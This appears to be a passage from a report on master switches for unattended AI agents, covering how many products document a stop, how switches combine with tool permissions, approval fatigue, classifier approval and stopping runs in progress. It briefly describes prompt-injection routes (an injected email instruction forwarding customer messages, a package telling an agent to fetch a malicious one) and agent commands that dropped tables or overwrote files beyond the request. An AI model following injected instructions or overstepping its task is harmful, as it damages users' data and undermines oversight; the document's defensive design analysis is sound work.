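Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes another entry, "cascading failures", as one fault spreading across agents, tools and workflows. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads to excessive orders. If one agent counts the stock and another places the orders, the second can still order 5,000 unwanted parts after the first is stopped. The company needs to be able to stop both agents and cancel orders already sent.

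NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. It recommends that organisations have ways to disengage or deactivate systems that don't perform as intended, but it covers AI in general and has no specific rule for scheduled agents. NIST's website also hosts OWASP slides on agentic security, which readers could mistake for NIST's own advice.

### How many products document a way to stop

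A company can follow this advice only if the product it uses has a suitable control and the company knows about it. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in their AI Agent Index, as the products stood on 31 December 2025.

The researchers started with 95 candidates from AI-assisted searches and kept widely used or commercially important products that handle general tasks without much setup. The final 30 were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each product from documentation, websites, demos and similar public material, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

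Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n had no documented stop even though they work autonomously. At least three are used for unattended work. Staufer and colleagues list watsonx and n8n among the platforms where an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works without human involvement. HubSpot's agents can also run in the background without approval when a trigger starts them.

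The paper's main text doesn't explain the other six products. The researchers recorded missing information separately from questions that didn't apply to a product, so it would be wrong to count all ten as having no stop button.

Staufer and colleagues report that some enterprise platforms only let customers stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, but don't name these platforms or say how many there are. Stopping everything is useful when an attacker may have reached several agents, but it is a poor way to deal with one faulty task. A company with 40 agents would have to turn off 39 working ones to stop the one writing wrong addresses, and its staff might put off the decision while the errors accumulated.

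Staufer and colleagues also looked for monitoring, which customers need to notice a problem in time. For 12 of the 30 products, they found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. On many enterprise platforms, it was unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

### What public documentation cannot show

The figure of 20 out of 30 counts agents with any documented stop, including a button that stops one conversation but doesn't affect scheduled tasks, so it doesn't measure how many have a master switch. The sample also favours prominent products and leaves out specialised ones such as GitHub Copilot, so it can't show what share of all agents people can stop. OpenAI's workspace agents and GitHub's automations appeared after the cutoff date.

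Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so their findings can't show whether a stop works, how long it takes or what it leaves running. A researcher who read only the documentation could have recorded OpenClaw's stop command correctly and still missed the problem Yue had with it. They could also wrongly conclude that a product has no stop button because its public documentation doesn't mention one.

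A stop control in a high-risk system would be of little use if only the developer knew about it. Under Article 26, deployers are expected to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, and they can't do this if the instructions leave out the stop procedure.

A company can learn more by testing a product before using it on real records. An administrator schedules a harmless task that adds a timestamp to a file once a minute for half an hour, then turns the switch off ten minutes into the run. If new lines keep appearing, the switch doesn't end runs in progress. She leaves it off past the next scheduled start to check that nothing runs, then turns it back on and watches for a catch-up run. She should repeat the test for each kind of trigger the company uses. To check whether the product halts in a safe state, she can have the task write each timestamp to two files and see whether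 they match after the stop.

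## How a master switch combines with tool permissions and organisational policy

A company usually has more than one switch. The sales manager's nightly inbox task may be subject to an organisation-wide setting, a setting for her workspace and its own pause button, and the agent's tools have their own rules. These settings can conflict, so the company needs a rule for combining them.

### The combination rule

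The rule has two parts, one for starting a run and one for each action during it. A run may start only if every applicable switch is on. An action may proceed only if the run is still permitted and either the tool rule allows the action or the tool rule requires approval and a live person gives it. In logical notation:

```
start = S1 AND S2 AND ... AND Sn
act   = still_permitted AND (rule = allow OR (rule = ask AND person_approves))
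```

S1 to Sn are the switches whose scope covers the run. A switch for unattended work doesn't apply when the manager starts the agent herself and watches it. If the tool rule is "deny", the second line is false even if someone gives approval.

"Still permitted" means that every applicable switch has stayed on since the run began. For example, an administrator might turn the switch off at 2:10 a.m. and back on at 8 a.m. so that the task can run again the next night. If the software checked only the current setting, a run that had been waiting since 2:10 could then resume, nearly six hours out of date.

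Turning the switch on permits the run but grants no tool permissions. If a product links the two, for example by skipping approval prompts whenever work runs on a schedule, an administrator who only wants an inbox summary by breakfast would also have to accept database changes that nobody has reviewed. Likewise, allowing an agent to edit customer records during the day shouldn't let it start by itself at night.

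### The inbox task with the switch on and off

Suppose the tool rules for the inbox task allow email, require approval for database writes and deny deletion.

| Action | Unattended, switch off | Unattended, switch on | Manager present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or send email | No run | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Write to the database | No run | Refused, or held for her | Proceeds if she approves |
| Delete a record | No run | Refused | Refused |

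With the switch on, the agent starts at 2 a.m., reads 60 messages and finds 12 customers with new addresses. It doesn't have permission to change records at night, so it emails the manager a list of proposed changes, which still saves her most of the reading. At 9 a.m. she checks the list and has the agent make the changes while she watches.

If she later wants the changes finished by morning, somebody has to edit the tool rule, perhaps to allow writes only to the address field. That is a separate decision, and the person who controls the switch may not be the one who makes it.

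Because the agent in the example may both read and send email, an injected instruction could make it forward customers' messages to a stranger without touching the database. The tool rules allow this, so the switch is the only control in the example that would stop it. A better permanent fix would be to split the email rule so that the agent can send email only to the manager.

### Deny-overrides and permit-overrides

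Access-control engineers faced the problem of conflicting settings long before agents. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing security policies, defines several ways to combine them. Each policy returns "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" (the policy doesn't cover the request) or "Indeterminate" (the software couldn't work out the answer, for example because of an error). A newer OASIS committee draft keeps the same four results.

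The combination rule for switches is a form of deny-overrides, with "off" as Deny and "on" as Permit. Under deny-overrides, the result is Deny if any policy returns Deny, however many others return Permit. Permit-overrides does the reverse.

Deny-overrides is not enough by itself, because it doesn't always return a yes or no. If the organisation's switch is on and the software can't read the workspace's switch, the result is Indeterminate, and something else has to decide whether the run starts. The standard has two methods that always return a definite answer, but their names are easy to misread. "Deny-unless-permit" returns Permit if any one policy does, despite sounding strict, so one switch that is on would override all those that are off. "Permit-unless-deny" returns Deny if any policy does, but treats an unreadable policy as permission.

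| Situation | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation on, workspace on | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Organisation on, workspace off | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Organisation on, workspace unreadable | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| No switch covers the run | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |

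The solution is to use two of them in sequence. The software first combines the switches by deny-overrides, then applies deny-unless-permit to that single result. Any result other than Permit becomes a refusal, so the run starts only in the first row of the table.

This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, one of eight design principles for computer security that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. According to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, the safe default is generally no access, and the system has to grant access specifically. Part of the argument is that people notice a missing permission sooner than a missing prohibition. If an administrator forgets to grant the inbox task something it needs, the task fails and the sales manager complains the next morning, whereas if the administrator forgets to forbid something, the task still works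 and nobody complains until the agent does damage.

A master switch that works as an explicit Deny stops everything at once and leaves the grants as they were. Under a strict reading of the principle, an administrator could instead stop an agent by withdrawing whatever she had granted. But a company with 40 agents might have several hundred grants, and she would have to remove each one during an emergency and restore the right ones afterwards. *A Contemporary Look* notes that Windows has this kind of "deny" right for files alongside the permissions that grant access.

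Products often start from the opposite default. Outreach's *How to enable and manage agents in AI Control Hub*, a guide for administrators of a sales platform, describes a setting that controls whether new AI features turn on automatically as they become available. A company that lets them turn on automatically could get a new background agent without anyone deciding to run it.

### Two products that resolve the conflict differently

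Google lets companies control which agents their staff can use in Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for workplaces. Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents* describes a general setting, which allows access by default, and a management list with settings for individual agents. An individual agent's settings override the general one, so Google suggests turning off the general setting and allowing only certain agents.

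When the general setting is off and one agent is individually allowed, that agent stays available, as it would under permit-overrides. Google's actual rule is that the more specific setting takes precedence, so an individually restricted agent also stays restricted when the general setting is on. This is convenient in everyday administration but less so in an emergency. An administrator who selects "Don't allow agent access" after a suspicious email leaves the individually allowed agents available, and those are probably the ones the company depends on most and has connected to the most data.

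The administrator also has a stronger control above both settings and can turn off the Gemini Enterprise service. Staff then can't use the product or its agents, and according to Google the agent setting has no effect. This is the control that works like a master switch, but it also removes features that aren't agents.

Raycast, a launcher for apps and commands, applies deny-overrides to its AI toggle. According to Raycast's *Organization-Wide AI Toggle*, turning AI off applies to everyone in the organisation, even people who also belong to organisations where it is on. A consultant who works for a bank that has turned AI off and a design studio that has left it on would lose the features for both clients, and the studio could not restore them.

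Her other memberships can't weaken the bank's rule, which is valuable to the bank if confidential text might be on her screen at any time. But the studio is restricted by a decision it had no part in. GitHub's rule for developers with licences from two separate enterprises usually has the same effect.

Raycast's toggle presumably has no effect in the newer Mac version or the Windows version, which don't yet support Raycast's enterprise features. Neither Google's setting nor Raycast's is limited to unattended runs, so both also stop people from using agents or AI features interactively.

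### Exceptions and what they cost

Some agents, such as an intrusion monitor or one that checks the nightly backups, may need to keep running while the rest are off. If the only switch stops these too, the administrator may hesitate to use it.

But every exception leaves an agent running when the company knows least about what has gone wrong. Exceptions also tend to accumulate, because people ask for them when stopping a task would be inconvenient, and nobody has a reason to ask to remove them.

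Permit-overrides is a risky way to grant exceptions, because anyone who can allow an individual agent can then defeat the switch. Keeping deny-overrides and narrowing the scope of the switch is safer. The person who controls the switch lists the exempt agents, and the switch returns NotApplicable for them. An agent's owner can't add it to the list. Each entry should have an expiry date, so an exception ends unless somebody renews it.

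The company also needs a second switch with no exceptions. The administrator uses the switch with the exception list for a routine pause, such as a weekend of database maintenance, and the second switch when she doesn't know how far an attacker has got. Under the combination rule, both switches have to be on.

### How people supervise agents when they are present

Tool rules that require approval assume that someone will consider the request. Evidence from daytime use shows how people supervise agents, and therefore the supervision that is missing when agents run at night.

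Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's API. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had it approve every action automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so these users had changed the setting.

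Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions anyway.

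Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Automatic approval is reasonable for an experienced user because she is watching and can step in. If she schedules a task to run overnight with her usual settings, its actions are still approved automatically, but nobody is watching.

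*SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3%. Anthropic had reported the opposite, that Claude stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. A company therefore shouldn't count on an unattended agent to stop by itself when it is unsure. Users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, which suggests how much correction an overnight run goes without.

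Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API, and Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run with 1,000 tool calls would include about eight irreversible actions. The rate for a particular task could be far higher or lower, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain because Claude may have misclassified some actions and Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones.

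Based on these findings, Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It says such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that the test should be whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the standard is demanding for unattended work. A nightly task meets it only if an alert reaches someone who is awake and can use the switch.

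### An approval prompt with nobody there

When an unattended agent reaches an action that requires approval, the software can refuse it, wait for a person or let a classifier decide.

Refusal follows from the combination rule because no live person has approved the action. The agent can continue with its other permitted work and list the refused actions for the morning. Like Claude Code's setting that turns unanswered prompts into denials, refusal suits independent changes, such as the 12 addresses, better than linked ones. The task's author can avoid a refusal halfway through a group of linked changes by having the agent request approval before it starts the group.

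A run that waits for approval can still finish, but the facts may change in the meantime. An agent might find a customer's address at two, the customer might phone with a correction at 8:30, and the manager might approve the old address at nine. The software should recheck the record before writing to it and confirm that the run is still permitted. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests what a company could measure when an agent hands control to a person, including how long someone takes to acknowledge the request, whether the agent's work so far is preserved, and what the agent does during the delay.

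A long queue of waiting requests also leads to poor decisions. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers who didn't know what the study was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 developers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. Paid testers have less to lose than people working on their own files, so real users may be more careful. Still, a manager who finds 400 requests waiting in the morning will probably not read the last hundred closely.

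*Agent Reliability Profiles* also points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. It recommends testing reviewers with proposals that contain a serious error and that the software will block even if the reviewer approves them. The sales team could add a wrong address to the manager's morning list once a month and see whether she notices.

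Anthropic gave the same 1,053 dangerous commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while a person rejected only six that the classifier allowed. This is strong evidence that a classifier does better than a tired person clicking through prompts. For an overnight run, though, the alternative is to refuse every action that needs approval, whether dangerous or harmless. Using the classifier instead lets the agent finish more of the work, but it let through 116 of the dangerous commands.

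Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but he points to the 11% that get through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. As an example of an attack that might succeed, he describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second, malicious package.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. The paper's method runs a command in a sandbox first and gives the approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the approver blocked the command because the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update the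 user wanted.

This method has a median approval time of 3.2 seconds, which is fast enough for overnight work. It suits files and databases that the software can copy. It would presumably help less with email, because the important effect is on the person who reads it.

A company that wants a classifier to decide at night should add "classifier" as a separate value of the tool rule, so that each action is set to allow, classifier, ask or deny. Editing a draft could then go to the classifier, while a refund would still need a person. If the classifier could answer "ask" requests instead, an administrator who selects "ask" may wrongly believe that a colleague will see the request, as could happen with Codex's fallback when a company forbids `never`.

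### How much a faster switch saves

Suppose the company does allow the inbox agent to write to the database at night, and one night it starts putting wrong addresses into the records. The damage depends on how fast it writes and how long it continues:

wrong writes = rate × (time to detection + time for the setting to spread + time to the next check)

In this illustrative example, an agent makes 30 writes a minute. Someone notices after 20 minutes and turns the switch off at once. The new setting takes one minute to reach the machine where the agent is running, and the agent's software checks it 10 seconds later.

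| Delay | Length | Wrong writes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 minutes | 600 |
| Spread of the setting | 1 minute | 30 |
| Next check | 10 seconds | 5 |
| Total | 21 minutes 10 seconds | 635 |

A switch that took effect instantly would prevent 35 writes, about 6% of the total, while halving the detection time would prevent 300. In this example, money is better spent on an alert for unusual numbers of address changes than on a faster switch.

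The result depends on the setting spreading quickly. Claude Code checks for new managed settings about once an hour, and a 60-minute delay alone would allow up to 1,800 wrong writes. If the setting spreads slowly, an administrator should use something faster in an emergency, such as disabling the agent's account.

"Detection" has to include the time until somebody uses the switch. In September, OpenAI's staff needed two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. At 30 writes a minute, a delay that long would mean 4,500 wrong records.

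Limiting the agent's writes can help more than either improvement. If the agent could make only three writes a minute, the same delays would produce about 64 errors. A cap of 50 writes per run would limit the damage to 50 writes, even if nobody responded until morning. The manager expects about 12 changes on a normal night, so the cap would rarely interrupt legitimate work.

### Ending a run in progress

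Once the switch is off, the software can stop the agent before its next step, let it finish the run or kill the process. According to Outreach's guide, when an administrator disables a feature, background processes already under way halt before their next step. The guide also lists some "Always On" features that administrators can't disable individually. Most of the vendors covered earlier are less explicit about how their broad switches affect runs already under way.

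Suppose the faulty run has 3,000 records to process, which would take 100 minutes. Stopping before the next step leaves 635 wrong records, as in the table. Killing the process as soon as the setting arrives leaves about 630. Letting the run finish leaves all 3,000 wrong, so that option makes sense only if the run is working correctly and the administrator is turning the switch off for another reason, such as planned maintenance.

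The difference between stopping and killing matters more when a single step is long. If one shell command processes all 3,000 records, a switch that acts only between steps can't take effect until the command finishes. Software can combine the two by requesting a stop before the next step and, if the current step hasn't ended after 30 seconds, killing the process and every program it started.

Killing an agent can leave it unclear whether its last action took effect. The agent might have sent a change to the database and been killed before the reply came back, so whoever repairs the work has to check the record itself. Stopping between steps avoids this because the agent's software has received the result of each completed call.

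Any of these stops can leave a task half done. Some tasks are easy to resume because repeating them does no harm. For example, setting a customer's address to 14 Mill Lane twice has the same result as setting it once. But adding a $20 credit twice would credit the customer $40, so the agent's software should give each credit a unique number and have the database reject any number already recorded. If a task can't be made safe to repeat, a person should decide which records still need work before anyone runs it again.

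### Credentials and the log

A switch that acts through the agent's own software can't stop a script that the agent has left running elsewhere. The company can partly close this gap by giving each run its own login, separate from the sales manager's, instead of a permanent password. The login expires after five minutes unless it is renewed, and the service that renews it checks the master switch first. When the switch is turned off, the script keeps running but loses access to the database within five minutes. At 30 writes a minute, that still allows up to 150 more changes, so expiry can back up the switch but not replace it.

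The log should record who changed a switch, why, and when each machine applied the change. It should also record the run's last completed step and any action whose outcome is unknown. It must include runs that didn't start, too. If the switch is off for a week and the manager receives no list of address changes, she may assume no customer has moved. Langdock, a workplace AI platform, handles part of this by notifying a task's owner when an administrator turns the task off.

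The log should record "Deny" and "Indeterminate" separately, even though both prevent the run. A Deny means somebody turned a switch off, while an Indeterminate means the software couldn't read a setting and someone needs to repair it.

### Who may switch back on

A task runs only if all its switches are on, and each switch is controlled by whoever is responsible for it. A sales manager therefore can't restart a task that the organisation has stopped, and a task she has paused herself stays paused when the organisation lifts its own stop.

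*Scheduler Settings*, an administrators' guide to a platform for company agents, describes a similar division. An administrator can disable scheduling for everyone in the account. If scheduling is on, the administrator can let workspace owners publish agents whose schedules are already active, and each user can turn off any schedule they don't need. In Langdock, an administrator can turn a stopped task back on only if its owner still has access to scheduled tasks. The task then waits for its next scheduled time, which avoids the catch-up runs that OpenClaw starts by default.

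A single on/off value causes trouble when two teams have different reasons for stopping the same work. Suppose the security team turns unattended runs off because of a suspicious email. An hour later, the finance team wants them off too, because the month's budget is nearly gone. On the first of the next month, finance turns the switch back on, and the agents resume work in an inbox that security hasn't finished checking.

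The product can prevent this by storing a separate hold for each reason, along with the name of the person who placed it. A run can start only when no holds remain, and only the team that placed a hold can remove it. Maintenance crews use the same method when each worker puts a padlock on a machine's power switch, and the machine can't start until every padlock is removed.

Someone else needs to be able to remove a hold if the person who placed it leaves the company or can't be reached. A second administrator could be allowed to do this after recording why. If anyone can remove a hold alone and without giving a reason, holds are no better than a shared switch.

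### The cost of stopping useful work

Stopping an agent that is working properly also does harm. If the inbox task is off for five nights and 12 customers move each night, 60 customers will have out-of-date records, and some of their orders may go to the wrong house. Stopping an agent that flags fraudulent payments could lead to losses within minutes.

A rough calculation, again with illustrative numbers, shows when it is worth stopping the agent before investigating. An alert suggests that the agent is writing wrong addresses, and checking takes ten minutes. If the alert is correct, the agent makes 300 more wrong writes during the check, which take staff ten hours to repair at two minutes each. If the alert is false and the agent is stopped, staff spend three hours finishing the night's work by hand.

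Stopping first is better if 10p is greater than 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that the alert is real. This holds when p is above 3/13, or about 23%. If the task can resume safely and a false alarm wastes only half an hour, the threshold falls to about 5%.

The threshold rises when a switch stops more than it needs to. If the only available control also halts 39 healthy agents, a false alarm might waste 30 hours instead of three, and p would have to be above 75% to justify using it.
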